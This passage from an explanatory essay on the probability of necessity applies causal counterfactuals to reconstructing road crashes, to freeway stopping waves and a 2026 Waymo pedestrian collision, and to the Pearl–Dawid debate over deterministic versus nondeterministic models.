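Modern cars also leave fewer marks. The Royal Society explains that anti-lock brakes, which the European Union has required on all new cars since 2015, usually prevent the wheels from locking. Any marks these cars leave are fainter, and different anti-lock systems slow the car at different rates. Many cars carry devices that record their speed and braking, although the accuracy of these records varies widely. A good record would remove most of the uncertainty about speed and friction, but the investigator would still have to estimate when the driver could first have noticed the pedestrian and how long the driver took to react.

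## Crashes with a partly known mechanism or several drivers

In the pedestrian model, a few equations describe what happens from the moment the driver notices the danger until the impact. Investigators have no such equations for how a driver loses control and runs off the road. Without them, investigators can often estimate the car's speed from tyre marks and damage, but they cannot calculate whether it would have stayed on the road at a lower speed.

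In *Speed as a Risk Factor in Serious Run-off-Road Crashes*, Davis, Davuluri and Pei reconstructed the speeds of ten crashed vehicles in Adelaide and ten in Minnesota, and compared them with the speeds of vehicles that had not crashed. This gave them a curve for each place relating speed to crash risk. In a longer report on the same crashes, Davis and his co-authors used the Minnesota curve to calculate the probability that a lower speed would have prevented each crash there.

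### Reconstructing the speeds

The Adelaide crashes came from the 1997 study that had also supplied the eight pedestrian collisions. Ten of its single-vehicle run-off-road crashes had usable evidence. In eight, the car had hit a fixed object, and the team estimated its speed from the depth of the damage, using 19 staged collisions as a guide. In the other two, the tyres had left yaw marks, the curved marks of a car that is sliding sideways as it turns. The radius r of a yaw mark depends on the speed v and the friction μ:

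r = v²/(μg)

With a friction of 0.7, a radius of 100 metres implies a speed of about 26 m/s, or 59 mph.

The ten Minnesota crashes were all fatal and happened near automatic speed recorders between January 1997 and June 2000. In five of them, the vehicle tripped and rolled over, and the team worked backwards from where it came to rest. One vehicle had jumped a ditch, so they used the equation for a falling object. For each crash, they drew ten comparison speeds at random from the recorder's data for an hour with similar conditions. In Adelaide, each crash had four comparison vehicles.

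### From relative risk to the probability of necessity

This is a case-control design, which cannot show how likely a crash is at any given speed. One in 11 vehicles in the Minnesota sample crashed, but only because the researchers chose ten comparison vehicles for each crash. The design can show how the risk changes with speed. The simplest version of the team's model is a logistic regression in which p is the probability of a crash at speed v:

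log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁v

Suppose we know the speeds of all 11 vehicles at a site and that one of them crashed. According to the model, the probability that it was vehicle k is

exp(b₁vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(b₁vⱼ)

The unknown b₀ cancels out. If b₁ is zero, each vehicle is equally likely to be the one that crashed, and a higher b₁ makes the faster vehicles more likely. In the second Minnesota crash, the car was going about 71 mph and the ten comparison vehicles averaged 55 mph, so this crash is evidence for a high b₁. The team combined all ten sets and allowed for reconstruction errors by giving each crashed vehicle's speed a probability distribution instead of a single value.

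The probability of necessity (PN) then follows from the excess risk ratio, if there is no confounding and a higher speed never prevents a crash. Because crashes are rare, the risk is nearly proportional to exp(b₁v). For an actual speed v₁ and a lower hypothetical speed v₂,

PN ≈ 1 − exp(−b₁(v₁ − v₂))

The Minnesota estimate of b₁ was 0.19 per mph, so each additional 5 mph multiplied the risk by about 2.6. For a car travelling at 70 mph, PN relative to 55 mph would be 1 − exp(−0.19 × 15), or 0.94.

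But ten crashes are too few to estimate b₁ precisely. Its 95% interval ran from 0.03 to 0.46, which gives a PN between 0.36 and more than 0.99 for the same car. Davis therefore averaged PN over the possible values of b₁ and of the car's actual speed, counting it as zero when the car was slower than the hypothetical speed. This average, a probability of avoidance, was 0.80 for the crash whose estimated speed was closest to 70 mph. It is lower than 0.94 mainly because PN cannot exceed 1, so low values of b₁ reduce the average more than high values raise it.

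### Is driving slowly dangerous too?

In 1964 Solomon reported that crash risk is a U-shaped function of speed, which seemed to rule out this use of the formula. He compared about 10,000 crashed vehicles with ordinary traffic on 600 miles of US highway. By day, the risk was lowest about 10 mph above the average speed and about 300 times higher at 30 mph below the average. If slow driving causes crashes, lowering a driver's speed could cause one, and monotonicity fails.

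Davis and colleagues describe two reasons to doubt the U shape. Solomon included turning vehicles among those that had crashed but not among the comparison vehicles. If a driver slows down to turn and is hit, the low speed may not have caused the crash.

Errors in measuring speed can also produce a U shape by themselves, as White and Wilson showed in 1970. Suppose that speed has no effect on risk and that traffic averages 60 mph with a standard deviation of 6 mph. If the police estimate the speeds of crashed cars with random errors that also have a standard deviation of 6 mph, the estimates will be more spread out than the true speeds. Cars at 42 mph and cars at 78 mph will then each appear to have about nine times the risk of cars at 60 mph.

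To test for a U shape, the team added a squared term to the regression, which lets the curve turn upwards at low speeds. In Minnesota, the curve fitted the data about as well as the straight line. Its lowest point was 10 to 11 mph below the average traffic speed, and 97 of the 100 comparison vehicles were going faster than that, so risk rose with speed over nearly the whole range of the data. In Adelaide, the coefficient of the squared term was close to zero.

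These results are evidence against a minimum near the average speed. But only three of the Minnesota comparison vehicles were below the turning point, too few to show what happens at very low speeds. The team also did not rule out that low speed causes other types of crash.

In the Adelaide data, almost every crashed car had been faster than all four of its comparison vehicles, so the data could not put an upper limit on b₁. The team therefore compared the ten crashed cars with all 604 comparison vehicles in the 1997 study, reasoning that road and weather conditions were similar across the sites. They estimated b₁ at 0.54 per mph, meaning that the risk rose about fivefold with each additional 5 km/h. In the original study, which combined all types of crash, the risk had only doubled. An investigator who applied the combined figure to a run-off-road crash might therefore greatly underestimate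 PN.

### Ten fatal crashes in Minnesota

The table gives Davis's probability that each fatal crash would not have happened at the posted limit, and at 55 mph, the national maximum from 1974 until Congress began to relax it in 1987. Each speed is the average of its reconstructed distribution.

| Crash | Road | Limit (mph) | Estimated speed (mph) | P(avoided at limit) | P(avoided at 55 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
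| 1 | Interstate, snow | 70 | 69.8 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Divided highway, snow | 65 | 71.0 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Interstate, wet | 70 | 71.4 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Interstate, dry | 65 | 81.4 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Two-lane highway, dry | 55 | 59.8 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 6 | Interstate, dry | 70 | 80.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 7 | Interstate, dry | 70 | 74.5 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 8 | Interstate, dry | 70 | 67.7 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
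| 9 | Interstate, dry | 70 | 80.4 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 10 | Interstate, dry | 70 | 73.3 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

In crash 1, the driver drove at about the posted limit on a snowy road where other traffic averaged about 57 mph. The probability of avoidance was 0.23 at the limit, but about 0.75 at the speed of the other traffic. Davis concludes that driving too fast for the conditions was probably a cause of the death, but exceeding the limit probably was not.

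The probabilities add up to 4.9 crashes avoided at the posted limits and 8.3 at 55 mph. All ten crashes share the same b₁, so an error in it would not average out in these totals. With the estimated speeds, the total for 55 mph would be about 4.1 if b₁ were 0.03 and 9.9 if it were 0.46.

### What the regression leaves out

Crashes 1, 2 and 3 happened on different roads in snow or rain, but their probabilities of avoidance at 55 mph are almost the same, because the cars were all travelling at 70 or 71 mph. In this method, evidence about a crash affects the answer only through the car's speed. The driver in crash 7 swerved to avoid a deer, lost control and rolled over in the median. Whether the deer was 20 or 100 metres away would matter with a full mechanism but makes no difference in the regression, so this crash's probability of avoidance, 0.89, is an average over all the ways a driver at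 that speed might lose control.

The method also relies on assumptions that a complete set of equations would not need. Comparing vehicles at the same place and in similar conditions removes some confounding. Snow, for example, both slows traffic and makes roads more dangerous, so mixing snowy and dry days could make slow driving look risky. But the recorders did not show who was driving. If drunk or inexperienced drivers tend to go faster and are also more likely to lose control at any given speed, b₁ is too high, and so is every probability in the table.

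The formula also assumes monotonicity, meaning that driving faster never prevents a crash. This assumption can fail, because a faster car might have passed before the deer reached the road. If it is the only assumption that fails, the formula still gives a lower bound on PN.

High speed alone was also not enough to cause these crashes. Davis notes that in most of the Minnesota cases, other drivers had passed as fast or faster without a fatal crash. Something else had to happen, such as a deer appearing, a slower vehicle merging, or the driver turning to deal with a child in the back seat. Davis, Pei and Morris (2005) reconstructed ten fatal run-off-road crashes in *Identification of Causal Factors and Potential Countermeasures for Fatal Rural Crashes*. They found evidence of excessive speed in five and improper seatbelt use in eight. In seven, a roadside barrier would probably have stopped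 the vehicle. These counts total 20, so several of the ten crashes must have involved more than one of these circumstances.

### How a slow reaction affects the drivers behind

On a busy freeway, the causes of a crash may be the actions of different drivers. One car brakes to a stop, the next driver brakes in response, and a "stopping wave" travels backwards until someone fails to stop in time.

Brill described the mechanism in 1972. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, write his condition for two cars as a structural equation. Let v₁ and a₁ be the speed and deceleration of the car in front, v₂ and a₂ those of the car behind, r₂ the second driver's reaction time, and h₂ the headway, which is the following distance expressed in seconds. The cars collide if

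v₂h₂ + v₁²/(2a₁) < v₂r₂ + v₂²/(2a₂)

The left side is the distance available to the second driver, and the right side is the distance needed to stop. If both cars have the same speed and r₂ equals h₂, the second driver starts braking at the same point on the road as the first and can brake just as gently. If r₂ is longer than h₂, the second driver starts braking further along the road and has to brake harder. The second car then stops in a shorter distance, which leaves less room for the third driver.

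Suppose all the cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the leader brakes at 3 m/s², and no car can brake harder than 8 m/s². Each driver brakes only as hard as necessary.

| Driver | Reaction time minus headway | Distance left for braking | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | – | 66.7 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 1 | 1.0 s | 46.7 m | 4.3 m/s² |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 36.7 m | 5.5 m/s² |
| 3 | 0.4 s | 28.7 m | 7.0 m/s² |
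| 4 | 0.3 s | 22.7 m | 8.8 m/s² |

Driver 4 cannot stop in time and hits driver 3. According to *Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways* (2021), which explains Brill's model, a collision happens when the sum of the differences in the second column exceeds

v(a_max − a₀) / (2a₀a_max)

where a₀ is the leader's deceleration and a_max is the hardest possible braking. Here the limit is 2.08 seconds, and the four differences add up to 2.2.

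The paper also reports that Chatterjee tested the model on video of 51 stopping waves on a Minneapolis freeway, using a version of the condition that allows for different speeds. None of the 35 waves that ended safely without swerving met the condition for a collision. In another 11, drivers escaped by swerving out of the lane, and all 11 would otherwise have met the condition. Three of the five crashes met it. The other two involved a sudden lane change and a driver who apparently never reacted, and the model covers neither.

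### Three collisions on video

Davis and Swenson (2006), in *Collective responsibility for freeway rear-ending accidents?*, applied Brill's model to three freeway collisions. They used video recordings to estimate each driver's speed, following distance, reaction time and braking, then simulated what would have happened if one driver had behaved differently. In each case, the short headways of the colliding drivers were probably a cause of the collision. At least one driver further ahead probably also had a reaction time longer than their headway, and the collision probably would not have happened if the two had been equal.

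Davis's *Indirect Clinical Evidence of Driver Inattention as a Cause of Crashes* gives figures for two of the collisions. In one, the first two drivers in a line of seven braked gently, at about 2 m/s². Driver 3 began to brake 4.2 seconds after driver 2. Drivers in surprise braking tests reacted in 1.1 seconds on average, and about 95% reacted within 2 seconds. From driver 3 onwards, each driver braked harder than the one in front, with rates rising from 3.8 m/s² to 6.2 m/s² for driver 7, who still hit the car ahead.

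Driver 7 reacted in about 1.7 seconds, faster than three of the drivers who did not crash. In the simulation, if driver 3 had reacted in 2 seconds, driver 7 could have stopped in time by braking at only 3.7 m/s². Driver 3's slow reaction was therefore probably a but-for cause of a collision between two cars further back, and an investigator who examined only those two cars would have missed it.

The other collision was more typical. Driver 7 took 3.2 seconds to react, and hit car 6, which had already hit car 5. If driver 7 had reacted in 2 seconds, they would very probably have avoided car 6.

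### Dividing responsibility among several necessary causes

In the numerical example, reducing any one driver's reaction time to match the headway would have prevented the collision, because the total would have fallen from 2.2 seconds to 1.9 or less. PN is therefore 1 for each of the four drivers, and the values add up to 4. The leader's braking was also a but-for cause. If the leader had braked at 2.5 m/s² instead of 3, the limit would have been 2.75 seconds and everyone would have stopped.

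PNs can also add up to more than 1 when the evidence is less certain. In each of the collisions Davis and Swenson studied, the colliding drivers' headways and the slow reaction of a driver ahead were both probable causes. If "probable" means more likely than not, each of these causes has a PN above 0.5, so their PNs add up to more than 1.

As with the match and the oxygen, the values can add up to more than 1 because each is the probability that one driver's conduct was necessary for the crash. Dividing each value by the total would not give a court fair shares of responsibility. In the example, it would assign 25% to each of the four followers, although driver 1 used up more than three times as much of the available time as driver 4. Dividing responsibility in proportion to the time each driver used up would give 45% to driver 1 and 14% to driver 4. That may seem fairer, but it doesn't account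 for whether a driver was distracted or had left a gap that most drivers would consider normal. PN can show that a driver's conduct made a difference, but the court needs another principle to decide how much that driver should pay.

Engineers face a similar problem when they add up prevented collisions. If longer headways and faster reactions would each have prevented the same collision, introducing both still prevents only one collision. Engineers can add up the probabilities for one measure over many collisions, as Davis did for the speed limit, but they can't add the probabilities for different measures in the same collision.

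The answer may also depend on whether the outcome is this particular collision or any collision in the line. Suppose a fifth driver follows driver 4 with a reaction time 0.5 seconds longer than the headway. If driver 4 had reacted sooner, the total would have been 1.9 seconds at driver 4 and 2.4 at driver 5, so driver 5 would have crashed instead. Driver 5 would also have crashed if driver 2 or driver 3 had reacted sooner. Only a faster reaction by driver 1 would have allowed everyone to stop. PN for the original collision is still 1 for all four drivers, but PN for there being any collision at all is 1 for driver 1 and zero for the other three.

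### Recent simulations of single crashes

Researchers now use similar simulations to test automated vehicles. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a method that rebuilds a crash in a simulator and replaces one of the vehicles with an automated one, while the other follows a predetermined path. Assuming a fixed path is reasonable for the last second before a crash, but less so over a longer period, when a real driver might respond to the automated vehicle.

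*CrashAgent* (2025) presents a program that reconstructs crashes from US government reports and then generates a version in which one vehicle behaves differently and avoids the collision. This version shows that the collision could have been avoided somehow. To calculate PN, the investigator would have to choose the alternative behaviour without regard to whether it prevents the collision, then repeat the simulation for all the conditions consistent with the evidence.

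A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how much depends on that alternative. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from between stopped vehicles near a school. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the car's speed as 17 mph and describes the girl's injuries as minor. The speed limit was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

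Waymo published its own counterfactual within days. According to its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas in its model a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo gives no range for the human driver's speed. The girl is hit in both versions, so the claim is about severity. On these figures, PN for the collision is zero if the cause is the automated system and the alternative is Waymo's attentive human.

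Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objects to this choice of alternative. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that the comparison should be with a careful and competent driver, who would have responded to the risks of the setting. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, noted that the crash happened during school drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to these conditions beforehand and avoided the need for an emergency stop.

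A slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. At a constant rate of braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph therefore takes the same distance as stopping from 15.9 mph. If Waymo's car had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped before the point of impact. By this rough calculation, PN for driving at 17 mph rather than 15 mph is 1.

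The remaining disagreement is mainly about what a careful driver would have done before the girl appeared, and the car's speed records are not enough to resolve it. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US government, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. In March 2026, the NTSB had video from the car and from a school camera but had not yet determined the probable cause.

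## Whether the answer depends on assuming a deterministic world

A structural causal model assumes that background values fully determine each outcome, so an investigator needs probabilities only because some of those values are unknown. Many statisticians distrust this assumption. If an outcome depends partly on pure chance, there may be no single fact about what would have happened without the cause. The probability of necessity (PN) would then have to be redefined or abandoned.

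### Dawid's objection

Philip Dawid, the statistician who questioned giving Y₀ and Y₁ a joint probability, uses aspirin to distinguish questions about the effects of a cause ("Will it help my headache?") from questions about the cause of an effect ("My headache has gone, but was it because of the aspirin?").

Suppose that in a large randomized trial, 60% of people with headaches recover within half an hour if they take aspirin, and 30% recover if they don't. This answers the first question, since aspirin doubles the chance of recovery. But for someone who took aspirin and recovered, PN could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, because nobody can observe the same headache with and without aspirin. To give a single figure, an analyst must assume something about how the two outcomes are related. Dawid objects that no data can check such assumptions, even though the conclusions may depend heavily on them.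 He also considers it fatalistic to suppose that each person has a fixed pair of responses.

According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), Dawid saw no point in developing a theory of the causes of effects in his papers from 1999 to 2006. His later work is less dismissive. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), Dawid and Musio accept that such questions need counterfactuals. They argue that knowing more about the structure of the problem can reduce the arbitrariness of the answers but not generally remove it. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he still finds "too many ambiguities" in using structural causal models for this purpose.

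### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that a counterfactual is shorthand for a set of predictions. By Ohm's law, if a resistor carries a current I₀ at a voltage V₀, then at a current I the voltage would have been V₀ × I/I₀. Nobody can pass two currents through the resistor at once, but an engineer can change the current a minute later and measure the voltage. This tests the claim about the earlier moment because the resistance stays the same.

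Pearl similarly interprets PN as the probability that a person whose headache went away after taking aspirin will benefit from it next time. Researchers could follow people through many headaches and check whether those whose headache went away once after taking aspirin benefit from it more often than average.

This test depends on whether what decided the first outcome is still present for the next one. In 1999, Pearl wrote that a counterfactual has predictive value if the mechanism stays the same and the unknown background variables either stay constant until the next trial or could be observed before then. A gambler's coin doesn't stay constant, because the next toss may land differently, but it meets the requirement for background variables if someone can look at it before the next trial.

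Suppose the researchers find that people who recovered after aspirin are no more likely than others to benefit the next time. Then whatever decided the first outcome did not last. It could have been a temporary condition that determined what would happen both with and without aspirin, or it could have been chance. Observing more headaches would not show which, so PN for the first headache could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

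Pearl also argues that Dawid's warning defeats itself, because a wrong assumption is harmless if the conclusion drawn from it has no practical consequences, and if the conclusion does have consequences, they will test the assumption. This is persuasive for a doctor who will treat the same patient again, but not for a court when the patient has died. The patient cannot be treated again, and an award of damages matters greatly to both parties but does not reveal whether the patient would have lived.

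The reply works best where the mechanism is known, and Davis adopted it for road crashes in 2006. He contrasts it with the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of a "chance set-up", a situation that produces stable frequencies from unpredictable individual outcomes, as tossing a coin does. If a road is a chance set-up, a lower speed limit can reduce the chance of a crash, but nobody can say that it prevented a particular one. Yet investigators find the causes of airliner and train crashes, which are too rare for stable statistics. Davis argues that they can do this because people design and build transport systems to behave approximately like deterministic mechanisms. An investigator who has the equations for braking can calculate a driver's potential response instead of assuming that one exists. This is compatible with Dawid's view, since he accepts that an essentially deterministic theory can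 support unambiguous conclusions about the causes of effects.

Pearl and Dawid disagree about what to do without such a theory. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, traces the dispute to hidden "response variables", which specify the outcome for every setting of the cause. Bob's four ways of responding to the captain's signal are the values of one such variable. Pearl assumes that response variables always correspond to something real. Dawid denies this and considers counterfactuals meaningless when the response variables don't correspond to anything real. Beckers agrees with Dawid that even simple settings may have no realistic variables that make the outcome certain, but he agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals can still have probabilities in such cases.

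### Three definitions

Let b(u) be the risk of the outcome with the exposure for a person in background state u, and c(u) the risk without it.

In a deterministic model, both risks are always 0 or 1, and the formula from the three-step procedure applies:

PN = Σᵤ 1[Y₀(u) = 0] × P(u | x, y)

Robins and Greenland allowed the risks to take any value in between. Pearl gives their 1989 formula for a person in state u as

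PN(u) = [b(u) − c(u)] / b(u)

Here the probability of necessity (PN) is the excess risk ratio for one person. If the exposure raises someone's risk from 1% to 4%, PN is 0.75. The formula in effect treats the original 1% as part of the 4%, so a quarter of the risk would have been there without the exposure.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, assume instead that the model is causally complete. This means that it includes every cause of the outcome, so any variation that remains is pure chance. The actual outcome then provides information about the background state but none about how chance would have fallen without the exposure. Their definition is equivalent to

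PN = Σᵤ [1 − c(u)] × P(u | x, y)

For the person whose risk rose from 1% to 4%, this gives a PN of 0.99, because a new draw at a risk of 1% would have a 99% chance of avoiding the outcome. If there are no hidden variables, PN is P(Y = 0 | X = 0), the proportion of unexposed people who do not have the outcome.

Tian and Pearl had suggested nearly the same formula in a footnote in 2000, for cases of intrinsic chance. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* also obtains a single value of PN by treating the outcomes at different settings of the cause as independent. The paper describes this assumption as reasonable if the analyst can observe everything that directly influences the outcome, but not if a hidden factor affects the outcome at both settings. Beckers says that such completeness is hard to establish in practice, but possible for computer programs and manufacturing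 processes, because people built them.

The nondeterministic definition redraws a variable only if at least one of its direct causes has changed. Otherwise, the variable keeps its actual value. If the gambler had bet on tails, the coin would still have landed heads, since the bet does not influence the coin.

### The leukaemia deaths again

If there was no confounding in the Utah data, the definitions give very different answers for a child who died of leukaemia after high exposure to fallout:

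| Treatment of chance | PN |
|---|---|
| Background variables settle the outcome | 0.375 to 1 |
| Individual risks, the same for every child | 0.375 |
| Nondeterministic model with no hidden variables | 0.9997 |

The deterministic range runs from 0.375, if every child who would die with low exposure would also die with high exposure, to 1, if none would. The individual-risk formula gives a single figure, the lower limit, because it is defined to count all of the low-exposure risk as risk the child would have faced anyway. Pearl reports that Robins and Greenland also considered the counterfactual PN and found that assuming the exposure lowers nobody's risk does not narrow its range.

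The nondeterministic figure is one minus the death rate at low exposure, which was 27.1 per 100,000. This figure hardly depends on how harmful the radiation is. If high exposure had caused only one extra death per million children, PN would still be 0.9997. If exposure had no influence, the analyst would remove the arrow from exposure to death, so the child would still have died under low exposure and PN would drop to zero.

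This model is incomplete for leukaemia because it implies that exposure to fallout is the only thing that makes one child more likely to die than another. Children also differ in their genes, their medical history and their exposure to other radiation. Pearl thinks that children who are more susceptible to nuclear radiation are probably also more susceptible to other causes of leukaemia. If so, the death of a highly exposed child is evidence that the child was already at unusually high risk.

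The effect of hidden susceptibility can be large. Suppose that only some children can develop leukaemia, that they all face the same risk, and that they are equally common in both exposure groups. The table shows models that all reproduce the Utah death rates:

| Susceptible children | Their risk at low exposure | Their risk at high exposure | PN, nondeterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.9997 |
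| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 2,305 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.375 |

The individual-risk formula gives 0.375 in every row, because the relative risk is always 1.6. The nondeterministic figure falls as the risk becomes more concentrated, since a child who died must have been susceptible and might well have died with low exposure too.

### What Watson and Beckers can prove

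Allowing for chance does not by itself change what population data can establish. Watson and Beckers prove that deterministic and nondeterministic models can produce the same joint distributions of the exposure and the two potential responses, so Tian and Pearl's bounds apply to both. Nondeterministic models are useful because they let analysts express assumptions that would make no sense if every risk were 0 or 1.

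One is stochastic monotonicity, the assumption that the exposure never lowers anyone's risk, so that b(u) ≥ c(u) in every state. Ordinary monotonicity would fix PN at a single value L, the corrected excess risk ratio. Under the weaker assumption, L is the lower bound and the upper bound is

L + (1 − L) × P(x, y′) / [P(x, y′) + P(Y₀ = 1) − P(x′, y)]

For the leukaemia deaths, this gives a range from 0.375 to 0.9998, which is almost no improvement.

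The margin condition assumes that in every hidden state, each risk lies between some small number ε and 1 − ε, so nothing is nearly certain. The probability of exposure can have a margin too. If every child had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying of leukaemia at either level of exposure, the lower bound for the Utah deaths would rise from 0.375 to about 0.61. Some of the risk would then be pure chance, which could have turned out differently. The death rates are equally compatible with this assumption and with some children having no risk.

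A third assumption, soft exogeneity, allows limited confounding. Hidden factors can change a person's probability of exposure by at most a chosen amount, δ.

Watson and Beckers tested the margin condition on data about education and income, removing age to make it a hidden confounder. The correct ε, about 0.12, reduced the width of the range for PN from 0.344 to 0.069. They call this ε optimistic, because real confounding is more complicated than a division into two age groups, and further hidden variables could only move the risks closer to 0 or 1. In a second test, based on a trial of a job-search programme, soft exogeneity with the correct δ narrowed the ranges by about 40%. The data can rule out some values of ε and δ but cannot confirm the right one, and a wrong choice can produce a range that excludes the true PN.

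The case study concerns whether to give a treatment when 49% of patients in a trial recover with it and 21% without it. Mueller and Pearl had argued that a doctor should also consider how many patients the treatment harms, meaning those who would recover only without it. Dawid and Stephen Senn defended the usual rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive. One of their objections was that the data usually don't determine the probability of harm.

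Watson and Beckers reply that a doctor may need only an upper limit on the probability of harm. Suppose the doctor will treat only if benefit is more than three times as probable as harm. Since the probability of benefit must exceed the probability of harm by 0.28, this condition is met only if the probability of harm is below 0.14. They add invented observational data in which 28% of people take the treatment and recover, 42% take it and don't recover, 14% recover without it, and 16% go without it and don't recover.

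| Data and assumption | Probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0 to 0.21 | Undecided |
| Both studies | 0 to 0.16 | Undecided |
| Both, with stochastic monotonicity | 0 to 0.115 | Treat |
| Both, with ordinary monotonicity | 0 | Treat |

On the observational data that Dawid and Senn used, the upper limit is 0.12 without any extra assumption, which is already low enough. In the table's example, PN is the probability that a patient who chose the treatment and recovered would not have recovered without it. PN lies between 0.75 and 1 based on the two studies alone, and also assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers the upper limit to 0.96.

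"Harm" has an unusual meaning here, for the same reason that the leukaemia figure was so high. If every patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a treatment, and the two outcomes are independent, the probability of harm is 0.25 even though the treatment is useless. Watson and Beckers acknowledge this and suggest that doctors should be less strict about harm when they use such a model.

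### Holding the reaction time fixed or drawing it again

In the example of the braking car, PN was 1 after a slow impact and 0 after a fast one. Those figures assume that the driver, who took either 1 or 2 seconds to react at 20 m/s, would have reacted in the same time at the 15 m/s limit. If reaction times are partly a matter of chance, one could instead keep the distance fixed and draw a new reaction time for the hypothetical case:

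| Impact | Possible collisions | PN, same reaction time | PN, new reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Fast | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Either | 7 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The three slow impacts happened at 32, 44 and 56 metres. At 15 m/s, the car stops within 32 or 44 metres only if the driver reacts in 1 second, which now has a probability of one half. It stops within 56 metres either way. PN is therefore (½ + ½ + 1)/3, or 0.67. The fast impacts happened at 20 metres (two rows), 32 metres and 44 metres, which gives (0 + 0 + ½ + ½)/4, or 0.25.

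Redrawing the driver's reaction time makes a slow impact weaker evidence. A slow impact suggests that the driver reacted quickly or was far away, and only the distance now carries over to the hypothetical case. A claimant with evidence of a slow impact would still meet the "more probable than not" standard, but by a much smaller margin.

The average stays at 3/7 because of the speeds in the example. At 20, 32 and 44 metres, the faster car hits the pedestrian whatever the reaction time, so the collision does not show how quickly the driver reacted. At 56 metres the collision does show this, but the slower car stops in time whatever the reaction time. With a limit of 18 m/s, redrawing the reaction time would raise the average from 0.14 to 0.21, because a driver who reacted slowly at 56 metres might react faster the second time.

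Even if reaction times involve chance, the driver's reaction time should not necessarily be redrawn when we consider a different speed. Under the nondeterministic definition, a reaction time in the model keeps its actual value when the speed changes, just as the coin's result stays the same when the bet changes. Redrawing is appropriate only if speed influences the reaction time. A model that left out the reaction time and gave only a probability of collision for each speed and distance would also lead to redrawing, but it would be incomplete, because the reaction time is a real quantity that a camera in the car could have recorded.

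Researchers could therefore test whether speed affects reaction times by making the same drivers brake unexpectedly at different speeds. A clear difference would mean the model needs an arrow from speed to reaction time. If there were no difference on average, individual reactions might still have changed, as the results of individual bets do in the gambler's game. Evidence about the particular driver can help more. If a video shows that the driver was looking at a phone when the pedestrian stepped out, the delay has a cause that would probably have been the same at 15 m/s. But no evidence can establish that the driver would have taken exactly as long to react, so Dawid's objection stands on this point.

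Physics limits how much this matters. If the driver's reaction time at the lower speed of 15 m/s had differed from the actual one by up to a quarter of a second, the stopping distance would have changed by less than 4 metres, which is too little to change the answer in five of the seven possible collisions. The other background quantities are easier to treat as constant. The distance was already fixed when the driver noticed the pedestrian, and the road surface is often still there for test skids the next day, so friction meets Pearl's condition of staying constant.

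No equation expresses the leukaemia outcome in terms of measurable quantities, and nobody knows how much of the risk is chance, so the discovery of a new cause could change the answer greatly. If researchers found that only the 1 child in 1,000 with a certain gene could develop the disease, the nondeterministic PN would fall from 0.9997 to 0.73, even though the death rates would stay the same. In the braking example, by contrast, a newly discovered reason for drivers' slow reactions would affect PN only through reaction time, which is already in the model.
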